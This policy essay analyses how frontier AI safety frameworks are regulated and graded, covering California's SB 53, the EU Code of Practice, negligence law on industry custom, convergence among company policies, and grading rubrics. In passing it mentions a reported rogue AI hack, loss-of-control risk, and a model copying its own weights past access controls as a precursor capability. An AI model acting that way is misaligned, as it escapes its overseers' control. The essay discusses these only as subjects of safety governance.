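SB 53 mainly affects large frontier developers, which are companies that had revenues above $500 million in the previous year and have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), such a company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework, the law's term for a frontier safety policy. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, most of which resemble elements in METR's catalogue.

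| What the framework must describe | Closest element in METR's catalogue |
|---|---|
| Incorporating national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" | None |
| Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | Capability thresholds |
| Applying mitigations based on those assessments | Deployment mitigations |
| Reviewing assessments and mitigations when deciding on deployment or extensive internal use | Halting deployment (loosely) |
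| Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | Accountability |
| Revisiting and updating the framework | Updating |
| Securing unreleased model weights | Model weight security |
| Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | None |
| Internal governance to ensure that all this happens | Accountability |
| Managing catastrophic risks from internal use of models | None |

There is no separate heading for halting development, capability elicitation or evaluation frequency, so a company could comply without promising to stop developing a model.

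It could also set its thresholds very high, because it only has to describe how it approaches them. The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in certain kinds of incident. But it doesn't limit how likely such an incident may be.

The company must then follow its own framework. If it doesn't, it faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a compliant framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about following its framework. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for these penalties.

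Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law* says the law results in a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate. This seems too strong. The legislature wrote that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care", but it put this among its findings, and the act contains no penalty for a company that carefully follows a weak framework. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) is closer to the text when it describes the law as a step back from direct mandates towards transparency and reporting.

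The phrase "industry-consensus best practices" seems to make common practice binding. The act doesn't define the phrase, so it is unclear which companies make up the industry, how many of them have to agree, or whether anyone checks that the practices are good. METR's catalogue and the Frontier Model Forum's brief would be obvious places to look for a consensus.

But a company only has to describe how it approaches incorporating these practices. It could probably meet this duty by explaining that it reviews them each year and adopts those it considers suitable. A practice becomes enforceable against a company mainly when the company writes it into its own framework.

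The act mentions best practice in two other places. In its findings, the legislature called publishing a framework "an industry best practice", but complained that not all developers were reporting consistently. It then made publication compulsory for the largest developers, so in this respect common practice did become law. Brookings argues that this makes competition fairer, since companies that already published frameworks no longer compete with large rivals that don't. The act also says that developers are "encouraged, but not required" to match or exceed industry best practices in the reports they publish about new models.

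Some of the act's requirements are based less on what companies were already doing. For example, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company covered by SB 53 that made its policy vaguer, as Google DeepMind did with version 3.0, would have to give a reason, although the act doesn't specify what counts as a good one.

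### Measurable tiers in the European Code

Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act, but they don't have to. They may choose other methods, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and the Commission's enforcement powers only began in August 2026. The relevant part of the Code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which independent experts drafted. Under Measure 4.1, companies that sign it define risk tiers, which work much like capability thresholds. The tiers must:

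- rest on what the model can do, though they can also take account of its tendencies or of risk estimates
- be measurable
- include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached

A signatory must also justify how its use of the tiers ensures that risk is acceptable. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests missed some of what the model can do or people find ways around its safeguards. Under Measure 4.2, it can go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable.

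This is much more than METR looks for when it counts capability thresholds. Amazon, for instance, would probably have to say how it measures the subjective terms in its weapons threshold. Tiers are also compulsory for four risks: weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Of the twelve policies, only Google DeepMind's covered all four, so the Commission cannot have arrived at this list by counting what most companies did.

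Signatories still choose how much risk to accept, as companies do under the Seoul commitments. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that signatories have to fix their criteria in advance, so they can't adjust their tolerance when deciding whether to release a model. But they can update their frameworks between releases if they record how and why, and give the new version to the EU's AI Office.

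Common practice enters the Code through three terms in its glossary:

- A best practice is a method "accepted amongst providers" of the most advanced models as one of those that best assess and mitigate risk.
- The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice".
- An appropriate measure is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is a best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative.

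Under the first definition, companies together decide what counts as best practice. If they all sincerely accepted a weak way of testing models, that would count as best practice until they changed their minds.

The second definition largely prevents this from lowering the standard. Signatories must have a state-of-the-art framework, and their model tests and risk modelling must be at least state of the art. A company can't meet these requirements by matching its peers, because the state of the art is by definition better than what they accept. An academic who published a better elicitation method could in principle raise the standard for every signatory, even if no company had adopted it.

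The state of the art is still a relative standard. The best methods in a young field may not be good enough, which is one reason to require separately that the risk be acceptable. The AI Office will also have to work out where the forefront is, and it may well start with the leading companies.

Many of the Code's measures need only be "appropriate", so common practice will sometimes be enough. But a signatory must record why it relied on a particular best practice and show that record to the AI Office on request. Widespread use of a method wouldn't be a sufficient reason if the method was unsuited to the risk.

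The Code also contains detailed requirements of its own. A signatory's security must at least protect against attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and a budget of up to €1 million. Required measures include encrypting model weights and checking at least every six months who can access them. A signatory can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

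The Code protects independent evaluators who publish their findings, which none of the twelve policies promised to do. Companies must give these evaluators access to most released models. They must not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules and publish, and they normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

| Who decides? | SB 53 | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Topics in the policy | The state | The Commission |
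| Where thresholds lie | The company | The company, but they must be measurable |
| Acceptable level of risk | The company | The company, with a justification |
| Strength of safeguards | The company | The company, but they must make risk acceptable and meet listed security objectives |
| Place of common practice | The company describes how it incorporates it | Sometimes "appropriate", never "state of the art" by itself |

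### Radios on tugboats

Critics of SB 53 have suggested another standard, that companies act reasonably. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasts the law with the version of New York's RAISE Act that the state's legislature had passed by then. That version required companies to have reasonable protections and not to release models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under such a rule, a company could follow its own policy fully and still break the law.

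American courts already apply a standard of reasonable care in negligence cases, and the best-known decision on how common practice affects that standard involved two tugboats. In March 1928, the tugs were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York when a gale blew up off New Jersey, and each tug lost a barge. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, with which its crew could have heard the weather warnings in time to take shelter. The trial judge found the tugs unseaworthy for this reason, and their owner appealed.

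In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against the tugs' owner even though tug owners did not generally supply radio receivers. In a passage that later courts often quote, Judge Learned Hand wrote that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices. He said courts must in the end decide what is required, and that some precautions are so important that "even their universal disregard will not excuse their omission".

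Custom is therefore evidence of reasonable care, but it isn't conclusive. If most companies take a precaution, this suggests that it is practical and that they know about the danger, so a company that leaves it out needs to explain why. If few companies take it, the precaution may be too expensive or not work very well, or the companies may all be saving money at other people's expense.

Some judges have given custom more weight than Hand did. In 1972 a federal court in Ohio cited the Second Circuit's decision to support the view that courts override an industry's custom only when later technology has shown the custom to be negligent.

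The traditional rule for medical malpractice gives custom much more weight. A doctor who did what the profession customarily does has usually met the standard of care, and patients normally need another doctor to testify that the treatment fell short of it. There are exceptions, such as a 1974 case in which the Supreme Court of Washington State held two eye doctors liable for not giving a young patient a simple glaucoma test, although the profession didn't routinely test people under 40. Many American states have since moved closer to asking what a reasonable doctor would do.

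Suppose an AI company releases a model without seriously trying to elicit its capabilities, and someone uses it to make a weapon. The company might point out that five of the twelve policies METR studied don't mention elicitation. Under Hand's rule, a jury could consider this and still find the company careless. Under the traditional medical rule, the company would have a much better defence if experts testified that its testing was normal for the industry.

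People usually defend the medical rule by arguing that jurors can't easily judge technical decisions and that the profession can be trusted to set its own standards. The first reason applies to AI at least as well as to medicine, but the second is much less convincing for a new industry whose members are racing each other and have no licensing system or shared training. Hand's rule therefore seems to fit AI better.

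SB 53's duties add to those under other laws, so it doesn't replace either rule. California has also treated voluntary safety audits much as Hand treated custom. According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), a separate law, SB 813, makes having an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" liability if someone later sues the company.

### Whether liability rewards vague promises

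Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety policy risked little more than criticism. Large developers can now be fined for this, which gives them a reason to promise less. If a company covered by the law promised annual external audits, as G42 did, and skipped a year, the Attorney General could easily prove the breach. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise like NVIDIA's, to pause development "when necessary", so a cautious lawyer would prefer that wording.

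The lawyer would also have a reason to copy other companies' wording. If the Attorney General objected to a passage, the company could argue that its wording reflected an industry consensus. METR (2025) has made this copying easier with a fill-in template that anyone can use freely. The template's example language draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on *Common Elements*.

This argument is plausible, but the incentive may be weak. A fine of $1 million is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to face it, though fines for several violations could add up. The original maximum was $10 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. xAI and Google DeepMind had already made their policies vaguer by the time the governor signed the law. They might have anticipated the law, but companies have other reasons to avoid precise promises.

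Vague wording carries legal risks too. If a company promises "appropriate" security and someone steals its model weights, a court will decide what was appropriate after seeing what went wrong. A company that promised particular measures could produce records showing that it took them. So a company that intends to keep its promises may be safer making them precise.

Liability probably discourages ambitious promises more than precise ones. A company would be safest with a framework that describes exactly what it already does reliably and leaves out anything it only hopes to achieve. Stelling and colleagues might score such a framework badly, but outsiders could rely on it. A more ambitious promise is worth less if the company can drop it whenever it becomes inconvenient.

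Companies might also divide their promises between two documents, putting modest ones in the legally required framework and bolder ones in a voluntary policy. OpenAI already has a separate document on legal requirements. The voluntary policy would still carry some legal risk, because SB 53 also prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever it makes them. But the law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would probably protect a company that sincerely changed its plans.

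There is little direct evidence of which of these incentives is stronger. One way to find out would be to grade the same companies' policies again and see whether the policies of companies covered by SB 53 have become vaguer than those of companies below its revenue threshold.

### What California still has to decide

Much depends on how California interprets SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. One early decision the report identifies is how detailed companies' frameworks should be. Companies can safely use vague, familiar language if California accepts a sentence or two on each of the ten topics, but that language could itself become a violation if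 the state requires enough detail to check whether a company kept its commitments.

So far, the law relies more on trusting companies than on verifying their claims. An earlier version, analysed by a California Assembly committee, would have required annual third-party audits, starting in 2030, to check whether developers followed their own protocols. The final act only requires developers to describe how they use third parties. Moses reports that audits under SB 813 are voluntary and that California law sets no substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. In September 2026, the governor ordered state agencies to develop recommendations, including on compulsory independent verification.

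The same month, Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that SB 53 had not applied to a hack involving OpenAI's AI. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called this a mistake. The act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. For example, a developer's loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. As of early December 2026, California doesn't appear to have publicly fined any company under SB 53, so it is hard to tell how strictly the state will enforce it.

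New York and Illinois have nevertheless followed California and enacted similar laws, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes "signs of an emerging consensus" on requiring companies to implement and publish safety frameworks. As with the companies' own policies, this agreement is only weak evidence that the approach works, because SB 53 inspired both states' laws.

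A newer Californian proposal relies much less on what companies already do. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) describes a bill that would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving AI developers could spend on getting AI to improve itself. The state's emergency services office would adjust the limits every three months, and the companies would have to publish or submit independently verified safety reports every month.

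## Whether companies are rewarded for conforming

Most frontier safety policies are older than the laws that now cover them, so legal duties can't fully explain why the policies resemble one another. Another explanation is that catalogues of common elements reward companies for conforming. This explanation combines three claims: that policies are becoming more alike, that catalogues are the reason, and that the result is worse than if each company had chosen its own approach. Policies could easily be converging for some other reason, or converging on something good.

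### How alike the policies are

Seven companies published their first policy after METR's catalogue of August 2024: Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA and Cohere. Naver first published its policy on 17 June 2024, ten weeks before the catalogue (NAVER, 2024), and Magic had published by early July. Clark (2024), a co-founder of Anthropic, described Magic's policy in his newsletter, *Import AI 378*, as another Responsible Scaling Policy.

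In METR's December 2025 count, three of the seven later companies have all nine elements, while Cohere has four. The seven average just over seven elements, compared with six for Naver and Magic. This difference is small, and two earlier policies are too few to establish a trend.

But policies can also converge within an element, which the count would miss. The Frontier Model Forum, in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), observed that companies' biological thresholds are typically "slight variations on the same core" idea, which is whether a model could significantly help people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The passages in METR's catalogue support this. Anthropic's threshold concerns people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, OpenAI's "novice" actors with basic relevant training,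 and G42's someone with only introductory experience of biology.

Companies can also make their policies more alike when they revise them. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) adds loss of control and harmful manipulation to the risks tracked in the first version, so it now covers all four risks that are compulsory under the EU's Code of Practice. Microsoft hasn't set thresholds for the two new risks yet and says it is still researching how to evaluate them.

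In the same revision, Microsoft reduced its commitment to discuss possible improvements to the framework from every six months to at least every twelve. According to the log, this aligns with "regulatory obligations". To match "emerging industry standards", Microsoft also now ties how often it repeats its deeper capability tests to material changes in a deployed model's risk profile.

The policies have converged somewhat, and at least one company has openly adjusted its own to fit what others do. But the changes went in both directions, and the policies still vary a lot overall.

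### What the Seoul commitments had already asked for

It is much harder to show that METR's catalogue caused any of this. Three months before the catalogue appeared, sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments, which called for much the same content. The table compares the commitments, as archived by AGORA, with the elements METR found in policies from before and after its catalogue. It leaves out Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, from whose policies METR drew its list of elements.

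| Element | Did the Seoul commitments ask for it? | Naver and Magic, before the catalogue (of 2) | Companies after the catalogue (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | Yes, though companies could define thresholds by risk instead | 1 | 5 |
| Model weight security | Yes | 1 | 7 |
| Deployment mitigations | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| Halting deployment | Yes, "in the extreme" | 1 | 5 |
| Halting development | Yes, "in the extreme" | 1 | 4 |
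| Capability elicitation | No | 0 | 4 |
| Evaluation frequency | Partly: before deployment, and around training "as appropriate" | 2 | 4 |
| Accountability | Yes | 2 | 7 |
| Updating | Partly: companies must explain changes | 2 | 7 |

The Seoul commitments include, at least in part, the four elements that all seven later companies have. One would expect this if companies were mostly working from the commitments.

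The later adoption of capability elicitation is probably the best sign in METR's data that the catalogue had some effect, because the catalogue includes it but the commitments do not. Naver and Magic left it out, but Meta, G42, Microsoft and Amazon later included it.

But two of these four companies had direct help from METR. Amazon thanks METR for feedback on its framework, and G42 says it built its framework in collaboration with METR and SaferAI. METR's staff could have recommended elicitation to both companies without anyone looking at the catalogue. Researchers were also learning more about elicitation at the time, so companies might have added it anyway.

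The companies' own accounts suggest that their frameworks came from the Seoul commitments rather than METR's catalogue. Microsoft writes that its framework "has its genesis" in the commitments, and Amazon presents its framework as consistent with them. Neither company mentions METR's catalogue when it explains where its framework came from. The timing is also consistent with this. The commitments asked for frameworks by the Paris summit in February 2025, and Microsoft published its first version and xAI its draft that month.

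The clearest case of reusing the catalogue is METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), the fill-in template that draws partly on it. All twelve companies had published a policy by the time METR last updated the template in August 2025, so the current version could only influence revisions to those policies and companies writing their first.

The Seoul commitments don't explain everything either. Six companies that signed them still had no published framework when METR compiled its index. Magic was not among the original sixteen signatories, yet its policy contains seven of the nine elements. Magic had presumably read Anthropic's policy, or METR's 2023 proposal, which also influenced the commitments and the catalogue. Because these documents share so many influences, we may never know how much the catalogue added, but there is little reason to think it added much.

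### Three ways organisations grow alike

Sociologists have long known that organisations can become similar even when nobody publishes a catalogue of their practices. In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described three reasons organisations in the same field end up with such similar structures: coercion, imitation and professional norms. They argued that this can happen even without evidence that it makes the organisations work better.

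Coercion comes from governments and others on whom an organisation depends. In the log for its 2026 revision, for example, Microsoft attributes the update to the EU Code and to the Californian and New York laws. Microsoft also now promises to publish material revisions within 30 days, the same period that California allows. Governments can also apply softer pressure, as Britain and South Korea did when they announced the Seoul commitments.

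Organisations are more likely to copy others that seem successful or legitimate when they don't know what works. Frontier safety involves a lot of this uncertainty, which may be why Magic seems to have imitated Anthropic. In a later version of its framework, NAVER says it has refined the document "in step with global developments", and G42 promises in its framework an annual external review that benchmarks the company against "industry standards". These statements show that both companies pay attention to what happens elsewhere, but not that they copied any particular provision. NAVER might just as well have meant new research by "global developments".

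Professional norms develop when people across a field share training, networks and advisers, and come to agree on what competent work looks like. Amazon writes that forums such as the Frontier Model Forum let it "adopt recommendations from other leading companies". G42 said when announcing its framework that insights from METR and SaferAI "helped shape" its governance and risk mitigation strategies.

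G42's policy then compared well with most others in both organisations' studies. This doesn't show that either organisation was biased, since a company that takes advice from people with firm views about good policies should do well when those people assess it. But the studies' agreement is weaker evidence of the policy's quality than it would be if neither organisation had advised G42.

A catalogue could encourage imitation by showing companies what others do, and contribute to professional norms by giving advisers a shared list. DiMaggio and Powell's theory suggests that companies would have converged somewhat even without a catalogue. The theory also doesn't imply that convergence is harmful, because organisations can copy good ideas as easily as bad ones.

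### What happens to those already ahead

A company that learns what its peers do could raise its standards or lower them. *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms* (2007), by Wesley Schultz and colleagues, describes the best-known experiment on this, which concerned household electricity.

The researchers left notes at 290 homes in San Marcos, California, telling each household how much electricity it had used and how much its neighbours used on average. They randomly chose some households to also receive a sign of approval or disapproval, which was a smiling face if the household used less than the average and a frowning face if it used more.

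Among households that received only the average, the heavier users cut their consumption by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, but the lighter users increased theirs by 0.89. Among those that also received a face, the heavier users cut theirs by 1.72, and the lighter users showed no reliable change. The smiling face seems to have stopped the lighter users from drifting towards the average. Unusually low readings tend to rise by chance, but this should have affected lighter users equally with or without the face.

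METR's catalogue is like the San Marcos notes that had no smiley face. In the December 2025 version, METR states that the report is "descriptive, not prescriptive" and does not represent its recommendations. A company that has promised more than its peers will therefore learn that it is unusual, but not that anyone approves. If companies behave like the San Marcos households, the disclaimer could make it easier for the leading companies to weaken their commitments.

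Microsoft's change from six months to twelve looks like an example of this, but Microsoft cited regulation as the reason and may not have thought about its peers at all. The effect should be weaker for companies than for households, because a household can use more electricity without its neighbours noticing, whereas a company that weakens a published policy may face criticism from researchers who compare the two versions. On the other hand, companies have far more to gain from relaxing a safety promise than households do from using more electricity.

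Ratings resemble the faces on the notes more than they resemble averages, because they show a company whether the rater approves. In *How Firms Respond to Being Rated* (2010), Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel studied several hundred American firms that received environmental ratings from KLD, an agency that advised socially responsible investors. Many received their first rating because KLD had decided to cover more firms, not because of anything they had done.

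Chatterji and Toffel then looked at the firms' emissions of toxic chemicals. Firms with poor ratings later improved more than other firms. The response was stronger among firms that could improve cheaply, and among firms in heavily regulated industries, which had more to gain from a better reputation.

This is encouraging for people who grade AI companies. Stelling and colleagues also expect public assessment to work partly through reputation, particularly where it affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But KLD's ratings and the emissions data came from different sources, so a firm could not lower its measured emissions just by writing a better environmental policy. If an AI company is graded only on its safety policy, however, the easiest way for it to improve its grade is to rewrite the policy.

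So far, there is little evidence that low ratings lead companies to adopt policies that score better. SaferAI published low ratings in July 2025, and within three months xAI and Google DeepMind had both released new policies that scored no better. But three months is a very short time to judge a rating's effect, and both companies may have finished most of the work before the ratings came out.

### How a shared benchmark can sink

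Convergence is most likely to cause harm when companies make their promises depend on what their competitors do. Several policies do this by measuring a model's risk relative to what others have already released.

Meta's first framework based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. If a competitor's model already enabled the same attack, Meta's model might not cross the threshold, however dangerous it was. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider how little risk a model adds relative to competitors' models. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and to press the US government to act.

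This kind of reasoning often makes sense for a single company. There isn't much point in guarding a model's weights closely if anyone can download a better model for free. METR's template, following the EU Code, therefore drops some of its security requirements for models less capable than one with publicly available weights.

The difficulty is "risk creep", which the Frontier Model Forum warned about. Suppose every developer may release a model as long as it adds no more than 10% to the risk from the models already available. After ten releases that each added the full 10%, the total risk would be about 2.6 times as high, even though every developer had followed the rule. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead to a "collective weakening of standards over time".

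A fixed point of comparison would prevent this. OpenAI's lower biological threshold compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and the version of Anthropic's policy that METR quoted in March 2025 used the online resources of 2023. A dangerous release by a competitor doesn't change either comparison. Amazon's threshold refers to other publicly available research and tools, without a date, so its models could become harder to classify as dangerous as those tools improve. Over time, however, a fixed date becomes a worse guide to what withholding one particular model would achieve.

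OpenAI has also tried to limit how far its standards can fall. Its framework allows it to reduce safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable protections. But OpenAI must judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge it publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Even if every company followed that last condition, standards could fall a long way, though not quite to the level of the least careful company.

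Companies can also use each other as a reason to be more careful. METR does this for biological and chemical weapons in its template, noting that the developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions because those models might have reached a dangerous level. A company that adopted the template's wording would presume that any model with similar results on relevant tests had also reached that level, unless later evidence showed otherwise. Precautions at one company would then lead others to be cautious, even those that would rather have waited for proof.

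Comparison with competitors can therefore raise or lower a company's standards, depending on what it compares. If it compares its risk with theirs, the most reckless developer gives everyone else an excuse. The most careful developers have more influence if the company instead adopts the precautions that others have taken.

### Why Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

Anthropic took the reasoning about competitors further in February 2026. Version 3.0 of its policy removed the commitment to pause unilaterally, mainly because Anthropic feared that less careful developers would set the pace if it did.

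Anthropic also had practical reasons. Ambiguous test results made it unclear when the promise applied. A single company may be unable to implement some of the strongest safeguards, such as security against the most capable governments. Governments had also been slower to act on AI safety than Anthropic had hoped when it wrote the original policy.

These are serious arguments. If Anthropic alone had paused, it might have delayed dangerous models by only a few months, and it would have had less influence over what happened next. Stelling and colleagues cite the revision as an example of a change that a company did explain.

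But the argument takes other companies' behaviour as given, and the original policy was supposed to change that behaviour by starting a race to the top. A company that promises to pause gives its competitors something to match, and gives governments and the public a reason to ask why those competitors haven't made the same promise. Withdrawing the promise removes that pressure. GovAI and one of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers raised concerns about the effect on other companies' policies.

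By July 2026, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their language about stopping. They may have been following Anthropic, or they may have reached the same conclusion separately, since all three face much the same competition. Companies can still stop when their safeguards aren't ready, as OpenAI did in August when it decided to pause some of its internal work on Astra.

Even so, these changes show how a benchmark based on common practice could weaken without anyone intending it. If METR repeated its count, it would have to decide whether Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry still amounted to a commitment to halt development. If it decided that they didn't, such commitments would be less common in the new count, and the next company to drop its promise would look less unusual, even if pausing were as necessary as before.

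Companies could avoid this by making conditional promises to each other. A company unwilling to pause alone could commit to pausing if named competitors did the same. It would lose little if they refused, and its promise would give them a reason to agree. However, such promises would be difficult to verify, and the companies would need to make sure they didn't break competition law.

### The case for convergence

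Convergence can be harmful, so it matters which practices companies converge on, but there are good arguments for wanting companies to be more alike than they are now.

Outsiders can't easily tell which of two companies is more cautious if each defines danger in its own way. Pistillo (2025) argues in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* that policies aren't harmonised enough to compare. Even a single policy can be hard to interpret. OpenAI's first framework, for example, referred to "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons, which reasonable people could read differently.

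Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, proposes a standard list of "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model must have before it can carry out a dangerous task. For instance, to copy its own weights to another server, a model must be able to find them and get past the access controls. If companies tested for the same smaller skills, outsiders could see how close each model was to being able to do something dangerous, and companies would have more warning.

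Pistillo wants official standards bodies to agree on the list, with input from academics and governments as well as companies. The Frontier Model Forum could first seek a preliminary consensus among developers. That would be quicker, but it would let companies write the first draft of the standard others will use to judge them.

Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, compared the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with international standards for risk management, such as ISO 31000. They found that the policies increasingly share a high-level structure but often differ in terminology and in how they implement that structure. They also found that the policies often leave basic matters implicit, including what the company means by risk, why it chose its thresholds, and how a test result relates to the severity and likelihood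 of harm.

The standards have clear answers to some of these problems. They define their terms, and organisations that follow them are expected to justify their criteria. They also distinguish the managers accountable for risk from the bodies that oversee those managers. But the standards are often abstract, and they weren't written with frontier AI in mind. The companies' policies include some measures that general standards rarely do, such as having outside experts try to defeat a model's safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the standards with the policies, which would move companies towards a standard from outside the industry instead of towards the average policy.

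Formal standards would be slow to change. ISO reviews its standards every five years, while Anthropic updated its policy from version 3.0 to 3.4 between February and July 2026. A standard that fixed particular tests or thresholds would probably be out of date before its first review. This is less of a problem for definitions and rules about who is accountable, which don't need to change with every new model.

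Companies can also share terms without making the same promises. Microsoft and Google DeepMind, for example, both refer to RAND's security levels, which lets readers compare how much protection each company aims for. METR explains that level 3 should stop criminal gangs and insider threats, while level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber powers.

Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company makes a commitment, others find it harder to claim that no company could. A company's safety team could use such a comparison to win an argument with management, but only about commitments that at least one company has made.

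Existing safety policies give a company that has never written one somewhere to start. G42 had outside help and planned to introduce its framework in three phases over more than a year. Without earlier policies to learn from, a small company might spend months rediscovering that it needs to protect its model weights, or decide that writing a policy was too difficult.

Companies that signed the Seoul commitments and then published nothing would clearly improve by conforming. Even an average policy would commit them to some protections and give outsiders something to hold them to. These companies are like the heavier electricity users in San Marcos, who cut their consumption when they learned how much their neighbours used.

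## Whether grading rubrics avoid the problem

A company with no policy might be safer if it copied an average one, but a policy can contain all the usual sections and still fail to stop a dangerous release. Two imaginary developers help show whether rubrics can detect such a policy.

Developer A has a long policy with all nine of METR's common elements. The policy requires A's strongest safeguards only when a model can guide a novice through every step of making a biological weapon without a mistake. A model that helped one in five determined novices succeed would fall below this threshold, so A would release it with ordinary safeguards.

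Developer B has a one-sentence policy. The developer will not train a frontier model until someone can formally verify that such models are safe, by proving mathematically that they have the required properties.

| Test | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| METR's presence count | 9 of 9 | 2 of 9 at most |
| The 65 criteria of Stelling and colleagues | Possibly over 90% | About 8% |
| The credibility criterion of Alaga and colleagues | E or F | A or B |

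Developer A gets a perfect score on the presence count because METR looks for a description of thresholds and doesn't ask whether they are low enough. Developer B has no weights to secure and no models to test. It might get credit for the two halting elements, although METR defines these as commitments to stop if dangerous capabilities emerge, and B would never reach that point. Even with credit for both, it would have half as many elements as Cohere, which has the fewest of the twelve real companies.

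On the 65 criteria, A's score would depend on how much detail it gave. The criteria for defining capability thresholds, and for showing that thresholds and safeguards together keep risk below the company's tolerance, are worth about 8% of the total. A could get zero on these and still score about 92% by fully meeting the rest.

A could score even higher by stating how much risk it accepts, for example that it would tolerate a 1% chance each year of causing a million deaths. No real company has stated its risk tolerance entirely as a probability and an amount of harm, and A might truthfully show that its thresholds kept risk below that level. It would lose marks mainly for not justifying such a large departure from the norms of other industries, a criterion worth less than 1% of the total. Stelling and colleagues could fairly reply that an explicit tolerance lets outsiders see what a company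 is willing to accept, and regulators would presumably react badly to A's. But someone who saw only the total score would think A had the best policy in the industry.

Most of the 65 criteria are written for companies that train frontier models, so B would score badly. Graders might give it full marks for putting development on hold, for its plans against loss of control (since formal verification is one of the methods listed in the rubric) and for a strong commitment from its leaders. Together these are worth just under 8% of the total, which is what Cohere scored.

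Grading B with a rubric for companies that build frontier models is a little unfair, but a less extreme company would have a similar problem. If it applied its strongest safeguards to every model, regardless of capability, it would lose marks for having no thresholds.

A does badly on credibility, or whether a policy would work if followed, because a model could become dangerous without triggering A's safeguards. B probably does well, at least for its own models, because its policy is close to the one Alaga and colleagues gave as a possible ideal.

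But B might have to wait a very long time. A proof covers only properties that someone has stated precisely, and it is hard to state mathematically that a model won't help anyone make a weapon. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, expect formal methods to struggle with large general-purpose neural networks, given long-standing doubts about how practical they are for much simpler software. Meanwhile, B's policy would do nothing about the risks from other companies' models.

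B would also do badly on some other criteria in the rubric. For example, its one-sentence policy doesn't name anyone responsible for following it. Alaga and colleagues report the seven grades separately, so readers could see that B's policy would work if followed but that B had done little to make sure it would be.

Of the three tests, only credibility ranks the two developers correctly. But the example makes this easy by stipulating that A's thresholds are too high. Real graders would have to work that out, often by asking experts, and the experts might not find A's thresholds unusual if every company had set its own about as high.

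### Common practice inside the rubrics

Other parts of the rubrics refer to common practice more directly. To judge whether a policy is feasible, Alaga and colleagues suggest asking whether other actors have "successfully done what the framework requires". A promise that someone else has already kept is more likely to be realistic, but the first company to promise something new would tend to get a lower feasibility grade than the companies that copied it. In September 2023, for example, Anthropic could not have pointed to any other AI company that had carried out a policy like its own. Graders can offset this disadvantage by considering a company's expertise and resources, which count towards the same criterion.

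The rubric's call for policies to reflect industry best practices has a similar problem. In the same part of the paper, Alaga and colleagues note that many measures for assessing and reducing risk are so new that "best practices do not yet exist". Until they do, graders will probably compare policies with common practices instead.

Graders can also conform to each other. Alaga and colleagues warn that when experts revise their grades after a discussion, as in a Delphi study, they might move towards the views of "leading" experts rather than the strongest arguments. If those experts have advised the leading companies, their views might be close to what the companies already do.

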